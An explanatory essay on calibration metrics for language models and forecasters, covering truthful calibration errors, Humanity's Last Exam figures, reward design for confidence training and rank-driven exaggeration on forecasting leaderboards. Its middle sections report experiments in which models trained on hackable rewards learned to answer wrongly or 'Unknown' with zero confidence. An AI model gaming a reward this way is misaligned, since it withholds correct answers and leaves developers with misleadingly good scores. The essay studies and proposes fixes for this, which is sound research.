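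*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to questions with more than two possible outcomes. In tests on image classifiers, switching from 5 bins to 2,000 reversed the apparent relation between calibration and predictive quality when calibration was measured with the usual confidence error. The paper's truthful errors showed the same trend with either number of bins.

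One of their constructions, which squares the errors and uses bins with equal numbers of answers, is very close to existing practice. *AssertBench*'s RMS error already does both, so by the same argument its square is truthful, apart from a possible leftover bin of a different size. In the 1,000-question example with bins of 50, and with tied answers in random order, the constant forecast would have an RMS error of about 0.069 and the informed one about 0.055. The choice of bins therefore determines which forecaster scores better, although neither error is far from zero.

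### Repairing the record as it grows

Forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast have another way to improve their calibration. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of an example by Haghtalab and colleagues. With 300 events, the first 100 are fair coin flips, the next 100 never happen, and the last 100 always happen. The forecaster knows these probabilities in advance.

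An honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on each of the 100 coin flips, and gives 0% to the events that never happen and 100% to those that always do. If 56 of the flips come up heads, the 50% bin has a gap of 0.06 between the forecast and the observed frequency. That bin holds a third of the forecasts and the other two bins have no gap, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02.

A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the flips but, after seeing 56 heads, keeps saying 50% for the next 12 events, which are certain not to happen. The 50% bin now contains 112 events, exactly half of which happened. The forecaster gives honest forecasts for the rest and finishes with an ECE of 0. If only 44 flips had come up heads, the forecaster could still have reached an ECE of 0 by saying 50% for 12 of the events at the end, which are certain to happen. The false forecasts do show up in the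 Brier score, which worsens from 0.083 to 0.093.

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed a measure that counts only a random half of the forecasts. The forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count, so it can't easily tell which ones to correct for. An honest forecaster's expected error on this measure is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error. Gokul and colleagues have shown that no measure for sequential forecasts can be perfectly truthful and also separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters.

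Their argument uses ten fair coin flips followed by ten events that are certain to happen. Once in 1,024 times, all ten flips come up tails. An honest forecaster then has ten 50% forecasts of heads, none of which came true, and looks badly calibrated. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the ten certain events ends up with 20 such forecasts, exactly half of which came true. With enough forecasts, any measure that separates good calibration from bad must give this second record the lower error. A forecaster who deviates from honesty only in this case therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

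This short version assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts, but the full proof doesn't need that assumption. It changes a calibrated record one forecast at a time until the record is miscalibrated, and at some step the expected error has to rise. A forecaster who reaches that step gains by misreporting. Dewasurendra independently proved related results with slightly different definitions.

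The impossibility matters less in practice than it may seem. The guaranteed gain from lying shrinks exponentially with the number of forecasts, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures on which honesty is optimal up to a factor that rapidly approaches 1. Most language model benchmarks don't reveal answers during the test, so the exact result of Hartline and colleagues applies to them.

Good calibration proves little about a forecaster's knowledge when the forecaster does get feedback. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that such a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of yes-or-no events without knowing anything about them, even if an opponent chooses each event after studying all the earlier forecasts and outcomes. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, the expected total calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on average error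 per forecast shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), falling to a tenth with a thousand times as many forecasts.

The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict the next forecast would make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points. With random forecasts, the opponent can't do this reliably, and the forecaster can use its past record to correct its errors. The forecaster learns nothing about the events themselves from this method. If they were fair coin flips, no forecaster could expect a Brier score better than 0.25, however well calibrated it looked.

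### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures for language models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, then reported the RMS calibration error. Before the questions were released, GPT-4o answered 2.7% correctly with a calibration error of 89%, and OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0% correctly with an error of 83%. Phan and colleagues interpret such errors as a sign of confabulation, because the models gave wrong answers with high confidence.

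That reading is fair for those models, since an error of 89% requires extreme overconfidence or underconfidence. But low errors would not have meant that the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If GPT-4o had given 3% confidence, roughly its accuracy, for every answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero.

Accuracy has risen a lot since then, and calibration errors have fallen. The table gives some figures from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026. The last column is the constant confidence that would give an overconfident model the same accuracy and error.

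| Entry | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Ranked second | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |

GPT-4o's original figures correspond to a constant confidence of about 92%. If a model's stated confidence stayed at 92% while its accuracy rose from 3% to 55%, its calibration error would fall from 89% to 37%. Much of the improvement since 2025 could therefore come from more accurate answers rather than a better sense of which answers are right. The second-ranked entry has a far lower calibration error than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at nearly the same accuracy, so the two do state confidence differently. But these figures don't show whether the second-ranked entry better distinguishes its right answers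 from its wrong ones or just states lower confidence throughout. An AUROC or a Brier score for each entry would help settle this.

Faulty questions also distort calibration figures. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the exam, and GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the revised questions and from 45% to 36% on the full set. Measured accuracy rose sharply on the revised questions, so a model could get a lower error there without becoming less confident.

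*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all correct, although in the second case it never hallucinates.

### Has anyone gained from it?

Many researchers still use ECE for language models, though they are usually aware of some of its faults. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports ten-bin ECE and the Brier score on three question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, but still reports ECE because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it.

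Some researchers also optimise expected calibration error (ECE) directly. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares ways of adjusting stated confidence, including temperature scaling with the temperature chosen between 0.1 and 100 to minimise ECE. On a task with 50% accuracy, a temperature of 100 would turn confidences of 80% and 95% into 50.3% and 50.7%, and ECE would be almost zero. The answers would stay in the same order, so someone could still use the numbers to pick out the riskiest ones, but a user who read them at face value would see no difference worth acting on. Using a proper score to choose the temperature would be just as easy.

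*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to exploitation in practice. Before any confidence training, the three models studied stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and were highly confident even when wrong. The researchers trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers and a Brier penalty on stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted probability between the few confidence values it used most, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

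The trained model's confidence also varied little between tests of different difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath set of mathematics problems than on the Math500 set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which teaches the model little about confidence values it rarely tries.

This result shows that ordinary training can lower ECE without making a model's confidence more informative, and reporting only accuracy and ECE would have made it look like a success. It isn't a case of gaming ECE, because the reward used a proper score and ECE was only measured. The evidence for deliberately constant confidence comes from constructed demonstrations such as mean replacement. No developer is known to have gained a leaderboard place that way, and there is little reason to try it on Humanity's Last Exam, because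 Scale Labs ranks entries by accuracy.

### What ECE adds to a proper score

Replacing ECE with the Brier score alone would hide whether a model is well calibrated. A Brier score of 0.24 could come from a perfectly calibrated model on hard questions or a badly calibrated one on easier questions. Someone who wants to know whether answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time needs the calibration error. The RMS version is also useful because its square is roughly the calibration term of the Brier score, so reporting both shows how much of the penalty comes from misstated confidence.

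ECE can jump when a tiny change in confidence moves answers into another bin, though this may matter little in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared ECE with a smoothed version that doesn't jump, and the two agreed closely on pretrained image classifiers. However, a forecaster who always says the average scores well on both versions.

*CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together for this reason. That combination catches the constant forecast, but it can miss a forecaster who gives right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A forecaster who always said 50% had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another forecaster, who knew how hard each question was but never looked at the answers,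 got respectable results, with an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

Even the Brier score loses its guarantee when a model states its confidence only in the answer it chose, as language models usually do. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models by the Brier score of these confidences. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of its answers right. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing with a 25% chance of being right and stating 25% confidence.

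A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has a Brier score of 0.25. This is worse than the 0.1875 of a guesser that is right a quarter of the time and always reports 25% confidence, even though the model answers twice as many questions correctly. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score and a perfect expected calibration error (ECE).

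Lu and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied a truthful measure to the confidence in a model's top answer. An answer that is right with probability q contributes q(1 − q) to the expected error even if the model's stated confidence is exactly q. This is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but only 0.09 for one with a 10% chance, so a model free to choose its answer would score better by choosing the worse one. Their correction adds the probability of being wrong, which makes the total 1 − q², or 0.64 for the better answer and 0.99 for the worse one.

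## Models trained on confidence that learn to answer wrongly

A model can get a perfect Brier score by always answering wrongly with 0% confidence, and in several experiments models trained on such scores learned to do so.

In reinforcement learning, a program samples many outputs from a model, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more probable. For questions with known answers, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that models trained this way tend to become overconfident. The obvious remedy is to have the model also state its confidence, and to add a proper score of that confidence to the reward.

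### Why a proper score can reward a bad answer

Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the expected penalty for a given answer is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right, but the rule doesn't ensure that the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. On a hard question, the model can't guarantee a right answer, but it can always avoid the penalty by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence.

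Some developers have trained models with rewards for calibration alone. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such reward as a betting game in which the model bets on its own answer. The paper cites a proof that the best strategy is perfectly calibrated, but a model can also be perfectly calibrated by always answering wrongly with 0% confidence.

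Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer helps, depending on the weight k of the Brier penalty. An honest model then expects to earn

p − k·p(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp),

while a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. At p = 0.3 the honest answer earns +0.09 if k = 1 and −0.12 if k = 2. The two strategies break even at p = 1 − 1/k, which is one half for k = 2 and two thirds for k = 3. If k is 1 or less, an honest attempt earns more than 0 whenever it has any chance of being right.

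If a log score of weight 1 replaces the Brier penalty, a correct answer given with confidence c earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c). An honest model, whose stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is −0.31 at p = 0.3 and stays negative until p reaches about 0.65.

| Expected reward for an honest attempt | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
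|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Brier only | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

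Wherever an entry is negative, giving up pays better.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence reward hacking as deliberately answering wrongly, or declining to answer, and stating low confidence to get more reward. It calls a reward scheme non-hackable if honest confidence is optimal and a calibrated model always gets more reward when its chance of being right goes up. Both conditions are necessary because a model can lower its own chance of being right by writing nonsense some of the time. With k = 2 and a real chance of 0.3, a model that always tries to answer and states 30% confidence gets −0.12. If it writes nonsense two thirds of the time and states 10%, it gets −0.08, and if it writes only nonsense, it gets 0.

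Their test for a non-hackable scheme uses f(c) and g(c), the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer given with confidence c. A calibrated model's expected reward is c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c), which changes at the rate f(c) − g(c) as c rises. The effects of changes in f and g cancel because a small change in stated confidence around the honest value doesn't affect the expected reward. Under a proper score, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so f(c) − g(c) is smallest at zero confidence.

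Developers therefore need to check only that, when confidence is close to zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. In the Brier version those rewards approach 1 − k and 0, so k can't exceed 1. In the log version they approach minus infinity and 0, so the check fails at any weight unless the developer keeps confidences away from zero.

### RLCR

Damani and colleagues set k to 1 and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The average reward for an honest attempt is then p². They prove that for any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence is honest, and that among answers given with honest confidence, it is highest for the one most likely to be right.

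They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two required paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third. The test questions in the table included both required paragraphs.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
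|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| RLCR with a log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

The top row gives the scores a model would get by always claiming 100% confidence. RLCR cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Much of the improvement in Brier score came simply from lower confidence, since a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. The model had also learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones, which accounts for the remaining 0.025 or so and the higher AUROC. This ability improved less in Qwen3-8B, where AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. Wang and colleagues, who trained the same model with a similar reward, saw no rise in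 AUROC.

RLCR's calibration carried over only partly to new material. On six other datasets its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone.

The bottom row shows the predicted collapse. Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained for correctness and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

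"Beyond Binary Rewards" tested the log version on a toy problem where the incentive to give up was strong. A hidden distribution generates numbers from 0 to 4, and the model sees up to five draws and predicts the next one. The prompt also allowed the model to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. The log version learned to do this nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00. The version with k = 1 kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. At that chance of success, an honest guess earns about −0.30 under the log reward and +0.12 under RLCR.

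The toy experiment is a constructed demonstration, and its prompt supplied the exploit. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log version showed no sign of giving up, but all the test questions had both paragraphs, so the test can't show whether it gave up on questions with missing ones. Its accuracy on the six other datasets was 53.6%, almost the same as after training on correctness alone, so a widespread collapse is unlikely. Damani and colleagues suspected that the behaviour depends on the data and model size.

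### Giving up on practical datasets

Tan and colleagues found the behaviour a year later with smaller models. Most of their runs used Qwen 2.5 3B, and some used Qwen 3 4B or Google's Gemma 4 E2B. They trained on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, as well as HotpotQA and their own version of it with paragraphs removed. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training with different rewards.

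| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% |

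By the end of training, a model with a hackable reward might answer "Unknown" with confidence 0. Qwen 3 4B was less affected, but its accuracy followed the same order. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, it answered 43.7% of questions correctly when trained for correctness, 41.7% with k = 1, 37.0% with k = 2 and 33.3% with the log score.

On that dataset, the 3B model gave up more often on harder questions. With k = 2, its accuracy was 84% of the correctness-only model's on questions with both relevant paragraphs, 55% with one missing and 46% with both missing. Under the log score, which has a higher break-even point, the figures were 32%, 15% and 10%.

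The break-even points don't predict every result. With k = 2, giving up should have scored better on the hardest third of BigMath, where the correctness-only model got 32.3% right, but the model trained with k = 2 still got 31.9%. On DeepMath it gave up even on the easiest third, where the correctness-only model had reached 53%. Low initial accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since before reinforcement learning the model was right only 25% of the time on BigMath and 28% on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the behaviour appears. Their prompts told the models to maximise a score that depended on confidence, which may have made the exploit easier to find, but models with the same prompts didn't give up when k was 1.

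These experiments are stronger evidence than the toy problem because the models learned to give up during training even though the prompts didn't suggest it. However, the models were small, and neither paper includes a commercial one.

### Excellent calibration, poor answers

Someone who checked only calibration would prefer the models that gave up. These are the results on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed:

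| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The model that answers the fewest questions correctly has the best ECE, Brier score and AUROC here, although adding the last two metrics to ECE is enough to detect a forecaster who always states the average. The model's AUROC is high because abandoned questions are easy to tell from real attempts. The problem is visible in its accuracy and in the last column, the average RLCR reward, which Tan and colleagues also report as a combined metric.

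Even accuracy can mislead if developers compare the trained model only with its starting point. Training with k = 2 seemed to raise this model's accuracy slightly, from 27.9% before reinforcement learning to 28.6%. Developers would have to compare it with the correctness-only run to see that the model could have reached 42%.

### Which rewards are safe

Secondary accounts of RLCR sometimes leave out the limit on k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Brier score is safe because it is bounded. But boundedness ensures only that some value of k is safe, and the Brier score is still bounded when k = 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives correctness an adjustable weight α in the reward and correctly derives that honest confidence is optimal for every α below 1. But if calibration gets the remaining weight, 1 − α, any α below one half makes k greater than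 1.

At k = 1, RLCR is right at the limit. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer with 0% confidence then earns the same reward as a wrong one with 0%. The incentive to attempt hard questions is also weak. An attempt with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.07 at k = 1/3.

They trained search agents, models that look up information before answering, with k = 1/3 and with a reward they designed. Under their reward, a correct answer with confidence q earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂q², so every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. Calibration error fell by up to 68% relative to the baselines, and accuracy under their reward stayed competitive.

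If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, this reward is the Brier version with k = β/(1 + β), multiplied by a constant, so β = 1/2 gives k = 1/3. If they differ, a model still can't raise its expected reward by giving up, but it no longer maximizes that reward by reporting its confidence honestly. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, a model does best by stating 33% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct.

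A small weight and a limited range of confidences can also make the log score safe. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 0.19 and allowed no confidence below 1/202. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the correctness-only run on all four datasets. They also prove that every non-hackable scheme is, up to constants, a weighted average of tests that penalise wrong answers at a stated threshold.

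A non-hackable reward can still train a model badly. One such reward is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's confidence. Training with it reached only 26.4% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 42.4% for training on correctness alone. This may be because the reward increases very little as the model improves on hard questions, roughly half as much as with RLCR.

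*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls the problem the "calibrated but wrong" shortcut and tries to block it with extra rewards. A correct answer earns 1. The model also gains β if it is certain and right or uncertain and wrong, and loses β otherwise. A further bonus or penalty applies to questions that the model had previously always got wrong or always got right. On all other questions, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns β if the model marks it uncertain, while an honest attempt marked uncertain earns β + p(1 − 2β) on average, where p is its probability of being correct. The honest attempt earns more only if β is below one half, so the shortcut returns if β is larger.

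Another approach is to keep the calibration reward away from the answer. Damani and colleagues tried this by applying the Brier reward only to the part of the output that followed the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the model barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that training confidence separately leaves the incentives for answering unchanged, and that the average confidence on each question will match how often the model gets that question right. A model could meet that guarantee even if it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence.

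### Refusing with zero confidence: gaming or honesty?

Some of the refusals seem sensible. When both relevant paragraphs were missing, Tan and colleagues' correctness-only model was right 21% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 94%. Most users would rather read "Unknown" than such an overconfident answer. The model trained with k = 1 did better than either the correctness-only model or a refusal. It was right 20% of the time and stated an average confidence of 34%, so users could ignore its guesses if they wanted to.

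The refusals are harder to defend when the model had both of the paragraphs it needed, where the log score cut accuracy from 63% to 20%. The model's 0% confidence was accurate for the answers it gave, but calibration measures only those answers, so a model can be perfectly calibrated while withholding most of the correct answers it could give. Developers can test for this by telling the model to answer anyway. If it is then right much more often than its refusals suggest, it was refusing some questions it could answer. Damani and colleagues used such a prompt for a different purpose, to get confidence figures from models they had trained to abstain.

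The reward in these experiments is also the same for "Unknown" and a plausible falsehood when both come with 0% confidence. The falsehood is much worse for anyone who sees the answer without the confidence score.

A developer may still want a model to decline when its chances are poor, for example if false answers could spread. Under a hackable reward, the cut-off is a by-product of the weight, and is 50% for k = 2 and about 65% for the log score. Tan and colleagues propose setting it deliberately by subtracting f(t) from a safe scheme's reward for correct answers and g(t) from its reward for wrong ones. The expected reward is lowest at t, so the break-even point is higher than t, although they describe t as the confidence below which abstaining is better. Starting from RLCR, an honest attempt with chance p of being correct has an expected reward of (p − t)² and a surely wrong answer gets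 t², so attempting is better only if p is above 2t. A developer who wants a cut-off of 30% should set t to 15%.

Tan and colleagues grade every refusal as wrong, so the calibrated confidence for "Unknown" is 0%. But if the sources don't contain the answer, "not enough information" with 100% confidence might be the best reply. They leave open whether developers should train models to give that reply or to guess with confidence near 0%. A grader could accept "not enough information" only on questions known to be unanswerable, because a model that got credit for it everywhere would earn the maximum reward by never answering.

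## Forecasting leaderboards that reward bold bets

A model that writes its own answers can escape a penalty by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong. It can't do that when forecasting elections or share prices, because other people write the questions and events determine the answers. The average Brier or log score of such forecasts is a sound measure. But leaderboards and prizes are based on rank, and a forecaster can raise its chance of coming first by making forecasts with a worse expected score.

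### How AI forecasters are scored

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that templates generate 250 "dataset" questions, such as whether a country will have more riots than usual next month, and the other 250 come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. ForecastBench computes a difficulty-adjusted Brier score for each half and averages the two. A new model appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

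Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for AI systems, uses the log score. Its *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the same question. Forecasters can't control each other's scores, so on any single question they still maximize their expected peer score by reporting the probabilities they believe. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, with $50,000 in prizes for outside developers, and ranked the bots by the sum of their peer scores.

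Papers on AI forecasters often report accuracy and calibration too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) advises against using accuracy as the main metric because it doesn't require honest probabilities. The paper also points out that a forecaster can score well on calibration by quoting base rates.

### One event behind a hundred questions

Suppose 100 questions all depend on one event with even odds, such as a close election. Every question resolves "yes" if one party wins and "no" if the other does.

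| Forecast on all 100 questions | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The honest forecast of 50% has the lowest expected penalty. Forecasting 100% doubles that penalty, but if everyone else forecasts 50%, it puts the forecaster in first place half the time.

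If the other forecasters report their true beliefs, a forecaster doesn't need to go that far. Saying 60% also wins half the time, and worsens its average score by only 0.01. But a rival can beat 60% by saying 61%, so competition pushes the forecasts towards certainty. A developer with two entries can guarantee one of them a perfect score by forecasting 100% with one and 0% with the other.

If the 100 questions were independent coin flips, the gambler would almost never win by claiming certainty. It would have to call more than 75 flips correctly to beat 0.25, and the chance of that is about one in eleven million. Small exaggerations would still help in an evenly matched field. If ten forecasters all say 50% on every question and ties are broken by lot, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them instead says 60% for a randomly chosen side of each question, it needs at least 56 correct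 calls to win outright and has a 14% chance of getting them. If it says 51%, it needs at least 51 and has a 46% chance.

Paleka and colleagues work through a milder case with the log score. A hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of flips will favour heads or tails, with the favoured side coming up two thirds of the time. Someone who has to forecast every flip in advance should give heads a 50% chance, which scores −0.69 per flip. A forecaster who always gives heads a two-thirds chance scores −0.64 if the flips favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails, or about −0.75 on average. With enough flips, the honest forecaster almost always ranks between one who bet on heads and one who bet on tails.

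Real questions also share hidden causes. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 forecasting American politics and economics for 2025. A good forecaster would estimate each probability under a Republican and a Democratic president, then average the two, weighted by each party's chance of winning. A forecaster built to top the leaderboard would pick a winner and forecast as if that candidate had already won.

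Bold bets can distort a leaderboard even when nobody intends them to. If many models' forecasts lean in different directions, the model that leaned the right way ranks first, and its score overstates its skill. The same can happen inside a company when a developer tests twenty versions of a system on one set of past questions and keeps the one with the best score, which may just have been the luckiest.

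### Why a contest can't simply use a proper score

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. It shows that these forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with one event and one prize. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

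They also prove that changing the scoring formula can't solve this. A contest without randomness has a finite number of possible winners, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same results, so honesty can't always be strictly better than every alternative.

Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance can be one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's, where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. In the example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports her honest 80%, and only 49.4% of the time if she reports 95%. The drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins. Even someone who foresees the event with certainty would win only 62.5% of draws against a rival who says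 50%.

A second version holds one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, it almost surely picks the most accurate forecaster. But it guarantees honesty only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which isn't true when the events share a cause, such as an election.

The effect of the exaggeration depends on how people use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Averaging tends to pull forecasts towards the middle, and exaggeration can offset that. Exaggeration doesn't help someone who wants to choose one forecaster and use its probabilities.

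### People who won this way

The clearest evidence comes from human contestants. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, runs a yearly competition to forecast the American college basketball tournament and lets each participant submit up to two models. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit. He then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this also diverts effort from forecasting the games to forecasting what rivals will submit.

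Paleka and colleagues quote a similar account from the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest. The winner estimated the chance of winning with a set of forecasts as the probability that they were accurate, divided by the number of competitors who had made similar ones. Under that formula, a less likely outcome can be the better bet if few others have chosen it.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments at the time gave people a reason to distort their probabilities to reach the top few places, and to keep useful information to themselves. They also found that Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, used an improper scoring rule.

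### Metaculus and the squared prize

Metaculus replaced its tournament scoring in March 2024. A forecaster's rank now depends on the sum of their peer scores. Their share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and forecasters with negative totals get nothing. In the site's announcement, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain advised forecasters to report their honest beliefs to maximise their total score. This advice is correct for the total score, but squaring the total changes the incentives for forecasters who want to win prize money.

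Suppose a forecaster would get a total of 600 by forecasting honestly, and either 1,000 or 0, with equal probability, by gambling. The gamble lowers the expected total to 500 but raises the expected square of the total from 360,000 to 500,000. If the forecaster is only a small part of the field, its expected prize rises by nearly 40%. A forecaster with an expected total below zero has even more reason to gamble, because honest forecasting would probably earn nothing and a very negative total earns no less than a slightly negative one.

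Metaculus considered paying in proportion to the total, which would have removed the effect of squaring it. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that this would have spread the money too thinly to reward the best forecasters. On past tournaments, squaring the total would have given the winner an average of 21% of the money and the top ten 73%. The old exponential formula would have given the winner 41%.

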